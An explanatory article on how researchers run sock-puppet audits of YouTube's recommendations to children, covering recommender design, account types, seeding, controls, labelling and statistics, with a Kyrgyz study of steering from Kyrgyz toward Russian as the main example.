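# Sock-puppet audits of YouTube recommendations to children

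## How YouTube recommends videos to children, and what an audit can ask

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers test an online platform with sock puppets, which are accounts or browser sessions that behave like a user, and record what the platform offers them. The sock puppets can be run by script or by hand. On YouTube, researchers have mostly used these audits to study political videos and conspiracy theories, but some have studied what the platform recommends to children. In those audits, the researcher gives a sock puppet the viewing habits of, for example, a six-year-old who likes cartoons, and records every video YouTube recommends.

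Recommendations deserve attention because they lead to more viewing than channel subscriptions or search, according to a YouTube blog post on the system, and children too young to type have few other ways to find videos. Some parents fear that their children will be shown violent or sexual videos. In Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic in Central Asia, caregivers fear that YouTube draws their children from Kyrgyz to Russian. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) uses an audit to test whether it does.

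### How YouTube picks a video

YouTube has to choose a few videos from billions in a moment. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe doing this in two stages. Candidate generation picks a shortlist of plausible videos from the catalogue, and ranking scores and orders them. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) still describes these two stages in the system that suggests what to watch next, with pre-ranking between them and other phases around them. A cartoon in a small language can therefore be missing from the recommendations because the candidate stage never retrieved it or because the ranking stage placed it too low, and an outside observer can't tell which happened.

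He and colleagues, who work at YouTube and Google DeepMind, also explain how part of the candidate stage now works. They further trained Gemini, Google's large language model, to handle videos much as it handles words. Each video gets a short code, computed from its content and from which videos people tend to watch together. The model takes in the codes of a viewer's recent videos in the order they were watched, along with data about the viewer and the video on screen, and generates the codes of videos the viewer may watch next. In their tests, the input had room for roughly the 100 most recent watches. The training examples are videos that real people clicked, and the engineers favour clicks that scored well on engagement and satisfaction.

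Scoring is especially difficult in Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, because viewers swipe far more than they press "like". YouTube therefore has to infer taste from watching, but people may finish a video out of inertia rather than pleasure. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first estimates how much watching to expect, given the video's length, the viewer's general habits and the session so far. It then treats the difference between actual and expected watching as evidence of how much the viewer liked the video. In live tests on Shorts, the model raised a main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The model's design creates a problem for auditors, because a sock puppet that plays every Short to the end would, on this logic, supply very little evidence of any preference.

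YouTube's Help page lists the main signals its recommender uses: watch history, search history, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, the "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons, and satisfaction surveys. A YouTube fact sheet from about 2021 adds the context of the viewing, namely location, language and time of day. Location appears to mean the viewer's and not the channel's, since YouTube has told creators that a channel's country setting does not affect recommendations (PPC Land, *YouTube finds no link between upload breaks and view counts*). YouTube publishes no weights for any of these signals. In its blog post, YouTube argues that it has no fixed formula to publish because the system keeps changing as viewing habits do.

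The recommender also compares each viewer with others who watch similar things. In the blog post's example, a tennis fan who has never played a jazz video may get jazz recommendations because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. Similarly, if most families whose children watch a certain cartoon in a minority language also play cartoons in the majority language, then even without any rule about language, the recommender may suggest majority-language cartoons to the next child who watches it, whether or not that child understands them.

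Besides considering viewing behaviour, YouTube demotes what it calls borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. It says it also weighs a channel's reputation and quality, using outside evaluators to judge how an average viewer would see the material.

### Where a child meets recommendations

YouTube recommends videos in several places, called recommendation surfaces, which draw on different signals. The homepage relies mainly on watch history. The "Up next" panel, which appears as a sidebar on a computer, relies mainly on the video now playing. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), an outside audit, found a similar pattern. In 2022, its sock puppets watched 40 videos on one topic, such as antitheism or the political right. The topic's share of the homepage rose, though never past half, while its share of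 the sidebar barely changed. An audit that records only the sidebar therefore measures mostly which videos YouTube pairs with the last one watched, and much less how it uses the child's history.

Autoplay starts the next video without a click, so a toddler may simply watch whatever YouTube offers. In the Shorts feed, viewers swipe through a personalised stream. Search results also count as a surface, since YouTube ranks them, but Liu and colleagues note that an earlier audit found no effect of watch history on search.

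How a child accesses YouTube matters as much as the surface where recommendations appear. YouTube Kids is a separate app for children up to 12, which YouTube's *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026) calls a "walled garden". According to YouTube's *Understand your choices as a family*, the app has settings for ages four and under, five to eight, and nine to twelve, and parents can also handpick the videos.

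A supervised kid account gives children under 13, or the relevant local age, a restricted version of ordinary YouTube. The parent picks one of three content settings: Explore (roughly suitable from age 9), Explore more (from 13) or Most of YouTube. Another YouTube page calls these settings Older Kids, Teens and Older Teens. Automated systems sort videos into the settings, and YouTube acknowledges that they make mistakes. According to YouTube's Help page on parental controls, parents can also block channels, switch off autoplay, and pause the watch history so that new views no longer affect recommendations. Since March 2026, parents have also been able to set the daily limit for Shorts to zero.

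Teenagers can watch everything on YouTube except age-restricted videos. YouTube limits repeated recommendations to them on a few themes, such as videos that idealise a certain weight or compare physical features. BestMediaInfo reported in *YouTube rolls out new tools for teens and families, here's what's new* that YouTube also builds its quality principles for teen content into the recommender. An auditor looking for filter bubbles, where recommendations keep repeating what the viewer has already watched, should expect teen and adult accounts to get different recommendations on those themes.

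Many children use none of these. They watch on a parent's account or in a browser where nobody has logged in, so the child settings do not apply. Shared devices are common enough that YouTube has introduced a new sign-up flow that lets parents switch accounts with a few taps. Availability also varies by country. Supervised children's accounts reached the Middle East and Türkiye only in July 2026, according to *YouTube rolls out supervised children's accounts to MENA and Turkiye* (Arab News, 2026).

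An outside researcher can imitate most of these situations, though some take more effort than others. A session without a login needs only a clean browser. A parent's account is an ordinary Google account on which the researcher plays children's videos. A supervised kid account must link to a parent's account, so the researcher has to act as both parent and child. With a teen account, the researcher has to consider age checks, because Google now also estimates age from account signals and viewing activity, according to Analytics Insight's *YouTube Adds New Parental Controls to Limit Teens' Shorts Screen Time*. YouTube Kids is a separate app, so tools written for the main site would need to be adapted.

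Even a sock puppet with the right account type needs some viewing history. If watch history is off and the account has no significant past viewing, YouTube shows a search bar and a menu in place of homepage recommendations, so the researcher has none to record. Outsiders also cannot reproduce a real family's account, whose history can mix years of football, recipes and nursery rhymes.

### What an algorithm audit is

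*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as querying an algorithm repeatedly and systematically, and observing its outputs to draw inferences about its hidden workings. Audit studies predate recommender systems. Researchers at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed them in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later, social scientists sent employers matched résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, with "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others. If résumés with one name get fewer replies across many employers, the name is the likely cause.

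In a paper also titled *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed doing the same to internet platforms and described five ways to do it.

A code audit means obtaining and reading an algorithm's code. Companies guard their code, and Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading it would help much anyway, because an algorithm's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. This is even more true of YouTube's newer models, which the company keeps retraining on new viewing data, so little of their behaviour is written in code.

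A noninvasive user audit collects information from people about their normal use, through a survey or records they agree to share, without disturbing the platform. But people misremember, and surveys are nearly useless with four-year-olds. The sample may also miss the group that matters, and without a controlled change the researcher cannot easily tell what caused a pattern.

In a scraping audit, a script repeatedly requests pages or results from the platform. This works well for studying what is public on the site, but it provides little evidence about what YouTube shows a viewer with a particular history, because the script does not act like a user.

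In a sock-puppet audit, computer programs impersonate users, though researchers now also use the term when a person operates the accounts by hand. In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer testers do the same job.

Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising of the five audit designs. They expected American computer-misuse law to make sock puppets impractical in many important cases, but researchers used them anyway. Policy bodies have since taken an interest in technical audits generally. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) reviewed the methods regulators could use to inspect platforms.

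Sock puppets let researchers audit recommendations to children without observing any children or showing them the results, an advantage that the 2014 paper did not discuss. A user audit would mean recording what real children watch at home, often on a device that the rest of the family shares. A crowdsourced audit with child testers would be worse, since it would pay children to watch videos that the researchers suspect are harmful.

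The other advantage of sock puppets is control. Two sock puppets can start from the same clean state, in the same town, at the same hour, and play lists of cartoons that differ only in language. If their homepages then diverge over many repeated trials, the language of the cartoons is probably the reason. Liu and colleagues made this argument when they compared their work with an earlier experiment in which real people installed a browser extension. Those people kept watching and clicking as they pleased, which made the experiment less controlled. Liu and colleagues also acknowledged that real users are more realistic than simulated ones. Sock puppets don't, for example, get bored or hand the tablet to an older brother.

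### Steering, compared with what

An audit can answer whether YouTube steers children only if it states an alternative to compare the recommender with. Steering here means the difference the recommender makes to what a viewer is offered or watches, relative to that alternative, whether or not anyone intended it. In the simplest case, an auditor measures the share of recommendations that are of a given kind, subtracts the share under the alternative, and reports the difference in percentage points.

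An audit's conclusion can depend on the alternative to which the recommendations are compared. Suppose 30% of the videos recommended to a sock puppet that imitates a child are in the family's home language. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Compared with | Home-language share there | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A new user with no history | 40% | 10 points away from the home language |
| An adult account with the same history | 30% | none |
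| All available children's videos | 5% | 25 points toward the home language |
| What the child would pick unaided | 70% | 40 points away from the home language |

All four rows could be true on the same afternoon. A critic and a YouTube spokesperson could each pick one and be right.

Comparing a child persona with a new user isolates the effect of watch history. Escher and colleagues compare a child persona that watches Kyrgyz cartoons with users who have not yet shown any interests. This comparison does not show whether the new user's page is itself lopsided. Comparing a child's account with an adult's isolates the effect of the rules YouTube applies to children, if everything else about the two accounts matches.

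Catalogue share, the proportion of available videos that are of a given kind, is a less neutral yardstick than it looks. Outsiders have no full list of YouTube's videos, and no recommender spreads its recommendations evenly over the catalogue. How concentrated they are depends heavily on the model. When He and colleagues counted how many different videos made up 95% of what each of two candidate models showed, the new model's count was 2.6 times the older one's for long videos and 13 times for Shorts. A change like that could plausibly make obscure videos more or less visible to a child whose behaviour hasn't changed.

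Most parents would compare recommendations with what the child would pick unaided, which is the hardest baseline to define. YouTube relies on a version of this baseline in its blog post, which cites published papers to argue that recommendations do not steer viewers toward extreme content and that what people watch reflects personal preferences visible across their online habits. That argument concerns news and politics, where most viewers are adults whose habits on other sites can be compared, whereas a five-year-old may have no online habits outside YouTube.

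Viewing habits on YouTube cannot show what people would choose unaided, because the recommender helped to form those habits. Chang and colleagues at Google treat watching as a joint product of the viewer's taste, the video, the session and the system's choice of what to show. A sock puppet avoids this problem only because it has no taste except the one its makers scripted. Researchers can use it to measure steering relative to a new user, an adult account and, with a decent sample of videos, the catalogue. To say anything about unaided choice, they also need evidence from real viewers.

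## How a sock-puppet audit is built, from watch history to statistics

An auditor who wants to measure steering needs a procedure that other people can repeat. Escher and colleagues ran a browsing experiment that is small enough to follow from start to finish. Their program opened Firefox, watched ten videos as one of four personas (a child or an adult, watching in Kyrgyz or in Russian), wandered through YouTube for eight steps, and saved what YouTube recommended along the way. They analysed 180 of these trials. Other auditors made different choices at almost every point, but the sequence hardly changes. Here it is as a set of instructions, including some safeguards that not every published audit has:

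1. Write down the personas, the baseline, the recommendation surfaces and the labels before running anything.
2. For each trial, open a fresh, isolated browser with no cookies or history.
3. Connect from the place under study and set the browser's language.
4. Play the persona's seed videos in random order, each for a set length of time.
5. Check that YouTube registered the views.
6. Record the homepage, then browse for a fixed number of steps, choosing each next video by a rule set in advance.
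7. At every step, save each recommended video's ID, title, channel, surface and position, with the time and the trial's number.
8. Run an identical twin of each trial, and a trial of every other persona, at the same moment. Then discard all the browsers.
9. Have two people label each video independently, without knowing which persona received it, and let a third settle disagreements.
10. Compare the personas' shares, treating the trial and not the video as the unit, and report the difference between twins alongside.

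### Starting clean

YouTube can recognise a returning visitor who never logs in through cookies, small files that a site stores in the browser. Escher and colleagues therefore ran each Firefox session in its own container, a software environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023), in *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, destroyed the container after each run so that no cookies carried over to the next. They also varied the browser type and screen size that each bot reported, in case these details affected the results. Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *It is just a flu*, an audit of pseudoscience videos, instead gave every profile the same browser and operating system. Both choices work, provided the technical details don't vary along with the persona. If all the child personas ran on one laptop and all the adult personas on another,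 researchers couldn't separate the effect of age from the effect of the laptop.

Browsing outside YouTube may matter too, because Google collects data from other sites that use its services. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, had logged-out sock puppets read news articles and then return to YouTube's homepage. In early results, recommendations in an ordinary Chrome browser moved very slightly closer to known false claims after the reading, but those in a browser that blocks trackers did not. Even a shift this small is a good reason not to look up cartoons in the audit browser before the trial begins.

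Location is easy to get wrong when an audit is run remotely. Escher and colleagues used machines in Kyrgyzstan, connected to public networks. Papadamou and colleagues sent all their requests through one server in the United States, which kept location constant but limits their results to that location. Escher and colleagues also set every browser's preferred language to Kyrgyz, even for the Russian-watching personas. This keeps the comparison between personas fair, but a family whose phone is set to Russian might see a different overall level of Kyrgyz in its recommendations.

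### Seeding

A sock puppet's persona comes from the videos it watches. Escher and colleagues could not take these videos from YouTube Kids, which does not cover Kyrgyzstan, so they searched YouTube for terms popular among children there and took the top ten results in Kyrgyz and the top ten in Russian. They did the same with adults' search terms. One author fluent in both languages compiled the lists and another checked them.

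Every Kyrgyz-child trial watched the same ten videos. The 47 trials of that persona therefore measure YouTube's response to those ten videos quite well, but its response to Kyrgyz cartoons in general less well. If the audience of one of the ten mostly watches Russian videos, that affects all 47 trials. Drawing new seed videos for each trial would remove this effect, but running more trials with the same ten won't. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, an audit of political bias, gave each of about 100,000 sock puppets its own random sample of videos from the assigned political leaning. Le Merrer and colleagues drew their seed videos at random from one of five large children's channels, such as ChuChu TV.

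The Kyrgyz and Russian lists probably also differ in more than language, since they contain different cartoons from different channels with different audiences. A tighter design would seed both personas with the same cartoons, dubbed in each language. Some of this material exists, since Escher and colleagues found Soviet-era cartoons with Kyrgyz voice-overs. The Russian versions would probably still have more views.

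Auditors disagree about how many seed videos are enough. Papadamou and colleagues used a stopping rule to look for the minimum. They had a new account watch pseudoscience videos, and after each one they returned to the same reference video and recorded its top ten recommendations. They stopped after 22 videos, when all ten recommendations had already appeared in earlier rounds. The weakness of this rule is that the pool of earlier recommendations only grows, so a full overlap becomes more likely with every round, even if the new videos have not changed YouTube's profile of the viewer. Papadamou and colleagues also describe only one run.

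Le Merrer and colleagues got a much lower number by measuring the homepage instead. They counted a recommended video as children's content if it was available on YouTube Kids. Before any viewing, about 94% of the homepage was not children's content. After a run of videos from children's channels, that figure settled at about 42%, with most of the change coming within the first three videos. Perhaps the recommender can recognise children's videos as a group more easily than pseudoscience about COVID-19. It may also matter that one team measured the homepage and the other measured the recommendations beside a single video.

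Most later auditors took one of these numbers and added a margin. Escher and colleagues cited the three-video result but used ten videos, because nobody had tested personalisation by age in Kyrgyzstan. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2023) cited the figure of 22 and used 32 in *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*. Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024) also cited 22, but used between 70 and 130 in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, which examined videos about abortion.

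| Audit | Seed videos | Time on each | Identity | Recommendations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escher and colleagues | 10 | about 5 minutes | no account | top 6 at each of 8 steps |
| Le Merrer and colleagues | 20, in a later experiment 5 | about 5 minutes | fresh browser | about 300 on the homepage, before and after each video |
| Chandio and colleagues | 32 | 10% to 100% of the video | accounts, or cookies only | at least 40 beside each video |
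| Papadamou and colleagues | 100 | half the video | accounts, with a no-account comparison | top 30 on the homepage, 20 in search, 10 beside a video |
| Haroon and colleagues | 100 | 30 seconds | no account | homepage and a trail of "Up next" videos |
| Lahsaini and colleagues | 70 to 130 | 3 minutes | accounts | recommended videos with "abortion" in the title |

More seeding gives a stronger signal but makes the simulated child less realistic. Escher and colleagues had spent months observing families in Bishkek and saw few children sit through a fixed list of videos. They considered even ten videos in one language an unusually strong sign of preference. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, lists a related limitation. Its simulated users each had a single interest, whereas real adolescents have several. A single-interest persona works well for testing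 whether YouTube responds to a signal at all, but it is a poor basis for estimating what the average child gets.

The time spent on each video varies even more than the number of videos. Escher and colleagues played each one for about five minutes, give or take 30 seconds, or to the end if it was shorter. Haroon and colleagues played each of 100 videos for 30 seconds. Both add up to 50 minutes of viewing per sock puppet, because Escher and colleagues used fewer videos. Haroon and colleagues needed more than nine years of playback across all their sock puppets, so auditors want to know how much of each video they need to watch. Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between watching 10% of a video and watching all of it. They hypothesize that YouTube counts a video toward later recommendations after 30 seconds.

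Playing the videos in random order helps keep the last one from skewing the results for a whole group of trials. Chandio and colleagues found that the last video watched can outweigh a long history before it. If every Kyrgyz-child trial ended on the same cartoon, the audit would largely measure the effect of that cartoon. Shuffling the list, as Escher and colleagues did, varies the final video from trial to trial, so its influence averages out across the group, although it still affects each individual trial.

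Most large audits run without Google accounts. Haroon and colleagues considered it infeasible to create 100,000 accounts, and YouTube can personalise through cookies. Chandio and colleagues compared logged-in sock puppets with logged-out ones that kept their cookies and found no significant difference in how popular or varied the recommendations were. But a logged-out sock puppet cannot test a supervised kid account. Escher and colleagues chose not to log in partly because earlier audits had found no significant effect from the age set in an account, but that result may not apply to supervised accounts.

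Auditors should also check that the seeding worked. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments with sock puppets and obtained the accounts' data under the European Union's privacy law. The records suggested that, in some set-ups, TikTok's recommender had ignored explicit actions by the sock puppets. Without that check, the auditors would have wrongly concluded that the actions had no effect on recommendations.

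*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes another check. The researchers trained ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning accounts, then looked at about 60 recommended videos per account to see whether TikTok had picked up the leaning. They retrained the accounts that failed and excluded any that failed again. This was reasonable because they were studying comment sections and needed personalised accounts. In an audit of recommendations, it would be circular. If an auditor excluded every Kyrgyz-child sock puppet whose recommendations did not turn Kyrgyz, they would discard the evidence that YouTube does not respond to a preference for Kyrgyz. The check therefore has to use something other than the outcome, such as the account's own viewing record.

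The new-user baseline has become harder to measure because YouTube's homepage now stays empty until a visitor has watched something. Escher and colleagues measured it by opening the homepage in a clean browser and saving the top six videos. Chouaki and colleagues had their sock puppets watch a sports video first and used the homepage after that as the baseline. Anyone repeating the Kyrgyz audit might have to do the same, and would need a starter video that doesn't signal a language. A wordless video might work if it isn't a children's video.

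### Browsing and logging

After seeding, the sock puppet needs a rule for choosing what to watch next. Escher et al. used a random walk in which the sock puppet, at each of eight steps, either picked one of the recommendations or went back to the homepage. Papadamou et al. picked at random from the top ten recommendations at each of five steps. Haroon et al. and Le Merrer et al. followed the video that autoplay would have started, as a toddler might.

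Because the sock puppet picks videos at random, any drift from Kyrgyz to Russian over the eight steps cannot come from its preferences. But the walk also changes the persona, since every video it watches is added to its watch history. By the end, the persona represents a child who liked Kyrgyz cartoons and then clicked on videos at random.

An audit cannot follow every path through YouTube's recommendations. Chandio and colleagues counted at least 40 recommendations beside each video, which makes about ten quadrillion (40¹⁰) possible routes ten steps deep. Each route would need its own sock puppet, because watching a video changes what YouTube recommends next. The researchers followed five routes: always the top recommendation, always the bottom one, and three in between, weighted toward the top.

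The number of recommendations to save depends on the question. The first six videos are roughly what a small child sees without scrolling. The 300 that Le Merrer and colleagues collected from each homepage give a far more precise estimate of the mix of recommended videos, but few small children scroll that far. Rank also matters, since a video in first place probably gets more taps than one in sixth. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021) recorded both the number of misleading videos and their rank. Papadamou and colleagues ignored rank, arguing that nobody knew how it affected viewers' choices. Saving each video's rank takes little effort and lets auditors decide later whether to use it.

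Auditors generally have the sock puppet scrape its recommendations from the page. The YouTube Data API, YouTube's official interface for programs, is much simpler to use but doesn't return what a viewer sees. In a 2020 comparison, Papadamou and colleagues found that the API's results resembled those of a browser with no history. The API could not supply a homepage, and it could not watch videos to build up a history. Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, notes that the API's list of related videos probably reflects similarity between videos and is only loosely related even to what a logged-out viewer would get. Lahsaini and colleagues scraped for the same reason. The API is still useful for facts about the catalogue, and Escher and colleagues used it to add up the running time of two Kyrgyz children's channels.

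Some videos vanish between logging and labelling because their owners delete them or make them private. Escher and colleagues dropped every trial that contained a missing video, which is why the number of trials per persona varies from 41 to 47. This is simple, but it can discard a lot of data. A trial with eight steps of six recommendations has 48 recommendations in total, so if one video in 500 disappeared before labelling, about 9% of such trials would be dropped.

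The larger risk is that videos do not disappear at random. If small Kyrgyz channels delete more or fewer videos than large Russian ones, the remaining trials are a biased sample. The risk is greater in audits of unsuitable content, because the worst videos are the most likely to disappear. An auditor can reduce it by labelling videos within days and by saving their titles, descriptions and thumbnails at the moment of capture. The auditor can also keep the incomplete trials and calculate the result twice, once assuming that every missing video was Kyrgyz and once assuming that none was.

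### Twins and other controls for noise

Two identical sock puppets rarely get identical recommendations. YouTube constantly adds new videos, may be testing several versions of a feature on different visitors, and runs on servers that may not hold the same index. Because the homepage also changes from one visit to the next, Papadamou and colleagues recorded each profile's homepage 50 times, ten minutes apart.

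A gap between two personas is no evidence that the persona matters if two identical sock puppets can differ by as much. Suppose a Kyrgyz-child sock puppet gets four Kyrgyz videos among its six recommendations, and a Russian-child sock puppet gets two. If a second Kyrgyz-child sock puppet, run with the same seeds in the same town at the same minute as the first, also gets two, then YouTube can produce a gap of two videos when nothing about the viewer has changed.

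Chandio and colleagues ran at least eight crawls for each setting they tested, keeping each crawl within a few seconds of its counterpart at every step. They measured the differences between crawls with the same setting and between crawls with different settings, then subtracted the first from the second to estimate the setting's effect. To see how far chance could move this estimate, they used a bootstrap, redrawing the observed differences at random a million times and recalculating the average each time. They counted an effect as real only if the middle 95% of those averages lay entirely on one side of zero.

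Researchers had already used the same test on search engines. *Evaluating Web Search Engines Results for Personalization and User Tracking* (2022) describes how an earlier team compared hired users' search results with those of a control account. The team concluded that search was personalised because the users' results differed from the control's more often than control results differed from each other.

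Twin puppets are comparable only if they run at the same time. If a Kyrgyz-child trial ran on Monday and a Russian-child trial on Thursday, they would differ by three days of uploads as well as by persona. Escher and colleagues ran 232 homepage trials in Bishkek and 232 in the village of Kochkor concurrently. Hoang et al. (2015), in *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, ran all their accounts at the same moment and directed them to a single Google server. Chandio and colleagues also fixed the server address, so that their requests at least went to the same region.

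The remaining source of contamination is carry-over from one action to the next. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) documented it on Google in 2012, when a search for "hawaii" affected the results of a following search for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so Hoang et al. left 11 minutes between searches. In the 2021 audit of misinformation bubbles, the YouTube sock puppets also sat idle between actions.

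Watch history doesn't fade in ten minutes, so waiting is not enough to deal with it. Escher and colleagues used each sock puppet only once. Papadamou and colleagues, who had only three trained accounts, instead finished each repetition by deleting the activity recorded since training ended. Chandio and colleagues found that clearing the history does change the recommendations, but they did not claim that a cleared account is as good as a new one. Single use is safer, and with logged-out browsers it takes only the extra time to seed again. Sometimes an auditor wants to study carry-over. To imitate a family that shares a phone, Escher and colleagues played ten adult videos, paused for five minutes, and played ten children's videos in the same browser.

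### Labelling

The audit saves recommendations as video IDs, so someone must then determine each video's language or whether it suits a child. Escher and colleagues collected 26,016 recommendations of 10,741 different videos. They hired students at a university in Bishkek who were proficient in Kyrgyz, Russian and English, and paid them $0.09 per video. The students watched each video on a custom website and labelled it as Kyrgyz, Russian, English, another language, or no spoken or written language. They could choose more than one label. Two students labelled every video, and a third broke ties. The first two rounds alone would cost about $1,900 and, at two videos a minute, take about 180 hours.

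Labelling each video only once saves more than half the labelling, because the average video appeared more than twice. But if the students mislabelled a cartoon that YouTube recommended in 200 trials, the error would count 200 times, so it makes sense to check the most frequently recommended videos again.

Auditors judge the quality of labels by how much more often labellers agree than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which Escher and colleagues report, is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people decide whether each of 100 videos contains Kyrgyz, and disagree on seven. If half of the labels are "yes", chance alone would produce disagreement on about 50 videos, so alpha is 1 − 7/50, or 0.86. Escher and colleagues got the same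 score, which is above the 0.80 that researchers commonly ask for.

If the two people are looking for something rare, such as violence in cartoons, and only 5% of labels are "yes", they would disagree on only about 9.5 videos by chance. The same seven disagreements then give an alpha of about 0.26, although they still agree on 93% of the videos. In an audit of unsuitable content, the percentage of agreement can therefore be high even when the labels marking videos as unsuitable are little better than chance.

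Some kinds of content are also harder to label. Papadamou and colleagues asked three paid online workers to judge whether each video was science, pseudoscience or neither. The workers' agreement was only 0.14 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure. Removing the 915 videos on which all three disagreed raised the score to 0.24, but it didn't make the workers any better at judging. The researchers then merged the science and irrelevant videos into one category. Reassuringly, when the first author relabelled 600 of the remaining videos, the workers' majority labels matched well.

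Language is easier to label but still needs rules. Escher and colleagues reviewed twenty disagreements and found that most came from unclear boundaries rather than carelessness. In one, the students disagreed about whether a "Tom and Jerry" cartoon contained English, because it opened with an English title card and nobody spoke afterwards. An auditor who cares about what children might learn to speak should probably label spoken and written language separately.

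Automatic labelling would be much cheaper, and Escher and colleagues considered it. The public models they found that supported Kyrgyz could classify text but not speech, and could not tell when a text mixed two languages. Titles were unreliable evidence of the language spoken in a video because YouTube automatically translated the titles of popular English videos into Russian. A program reading the title would label such a video Russian although a child would hear English. It would also label a wordless cartoon Russian if the title was in Russian.

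Models have improved quickly since those experiments, so this judgement may be out of date. An auditor starting now should use a few hundred hand-labelled videos to test a current model that can process sound and images, and report how well its labels agree with people's. The test should include many Kyrgyz videos, because good results on Russian and English could hide poor results on Kyrgyz.

Papadamou and colleagues used a classifier, which was right 79% of the time in tests, to flag possible pseudoscience, and the first author then checked every flagged video. This check removes false alarms but doesn't find videos the classifier missed, so their totals are minimums.

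Le Merrer and colleagues labelled each recommended video by looking it up on YouTube Kids, where a page tag gives the intended age group, instead of using people or classifiers. They treated any video missing from the app as an adult one. This labelled all but 533 of 5.7 million recommendations. But the method reproduces YouTube's own judgement of what suits a child, so it can't be used to check that judgement, and it would not help in Kyrgyzstan.

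### Odds ratios

Escher and colleagues, like many auditors, report odds ratios. Suppose that Kyrgyz-language videos make up 40% of the recommendations to one persona and 25% of those to another. The odds of a Kyrgyz video are 40 to 60, or 0.67, for the first persona and 25 to 75, or 0.33, for the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.

The odds ratio here is 2, but the first persona gets only 1.6 times as many Kyrgyz videos as the second, a difference of 15 percentage points. The same odds ratio also describes shares of 1% and about 2%, a difference a family would hardly notice, and shares of 90% and about 95%. A reader therefore needs the shares as well as the ratio.

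Auditors use odds because of the statistical models they fit. Escher and colleagues used binomial regressions, which estimate the logarithm of the odds that a recommended video is in a given language. For the browsing experiment, the model included that language, whether the persona was a child or an adult, which language the persona had watched, the step of the walk, and the combinations of these. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps every predicted share between 0% and 100%. An effect of 0.69 on this scale corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.

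They also adjusted for the number of comparisons. Five language labels make ten possible pairs, and each pair could show a significant difference by chance. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so each p-value had to be below 0.005. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none.

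When an audit compares two languages in the same set of recommendations, their shares tend to move in opposite directions, because a slot that goes to a Russian video cannot go to a Kyrgyz one. If 282 independent recommendations are 40% Kyrgyz and 40% Russian, with one language per video, the margin of error on the difference between the shares is over 10 points. Treating the shares as if they came from separate samples gives a margin of only about 8 points. The regressions that Escher and colleagues describe appear to treat the languages as separate, which would make such comparisons look somewhat more certain than they are.

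### Why 282 videos are not 282 observations

The biggest statistical risk in these audits is treating each video as an independent observation when the independent unit is the trial. Escher and colleagues ran 47 trials of the Kyrgyz-child persona and saved the top six recommendations at each step, or 282 videos per step. If those videos were independent, an estimated share of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±6 percentage points.

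They are not independent. Six videos on the same page respond to the same history, the same last-watched video and the same server. If one is in Russian, the others are more likely to be too. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if videos in the same trial are no more alike than videos from different trials, and 1 if they always share the same label. They then calculate the design effect, the factor by which the sample shrinks in value:

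design effect = 1 + (videos per trial − 1) × correlation

With six videos per trial and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3, or 2.5. The 282 videos carry about as much information as 113 independent ones, and the margin of error around 50% widens from about 6 points to about 9.

The odds ratio also becomes less certain. With 282 videos for each persona in the earlier example, an odds ratio of 2 would have a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.9 if the videos were independent, and about 1.1 to 3.5 with a design effect of 2.5. The same correction would raise a p-value of 0.01 to about 0.10, which most researchers would not call significant.

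Saving more videos per trial hardly helps. Over all eight steps, 47 trials yield 2,256 videos. If the correlation stayed at 0.3 throughout, these would give only about as much information as 149 independent videos, and longer trials could never raise that number above 157, which is 47 divided by 0.3. The correlation between distant steps is probably lower, so the effective number would be somewhat higher. Still, an auditor with spare machine time should run more trials rather than longer ones.

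The regressions that Escher and colleagues describe have no term for the trial, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The size of the error depends on how strongly results within a trial are correlated, which anyone with the trial-level data could estimate. The strongest results would probably remain significant after a correction, but those near the threshold might not.

An auditor can correct for the similarity of videos within a trial by adding a term for the trial to the regression, or by running a bootstrap that redraws whole trials instead of single videos. The simplest way is to calculate one Kyrgyz share per trial and compare the 47 shares for one persona with those for another. The spread among the 47 shows how much identical sock puppets differ, so the test checks whether the personas differ by more than that.

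## The Kyrgyz audit: does YouTube steer children toward Russian?

The best evidence that YouTube steers children toward Russian comes from its search results. When Escher and colleagues ran popular children's searches from Kyrgyzstan, YouTube returned mostly Russian videos. It also favoured Russian for search terms that look the same in Kyrgyz and Russian. The evidence from the rest of the site is weaker. A new visitor in Bishkek, the capital, got about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones on the homepage. A sock puppet that had watched ten Kyrgyz cartoons got fewer Kyrgyz recommendations as it browsed, but the videos that came to outnumber them were in English or had no words.

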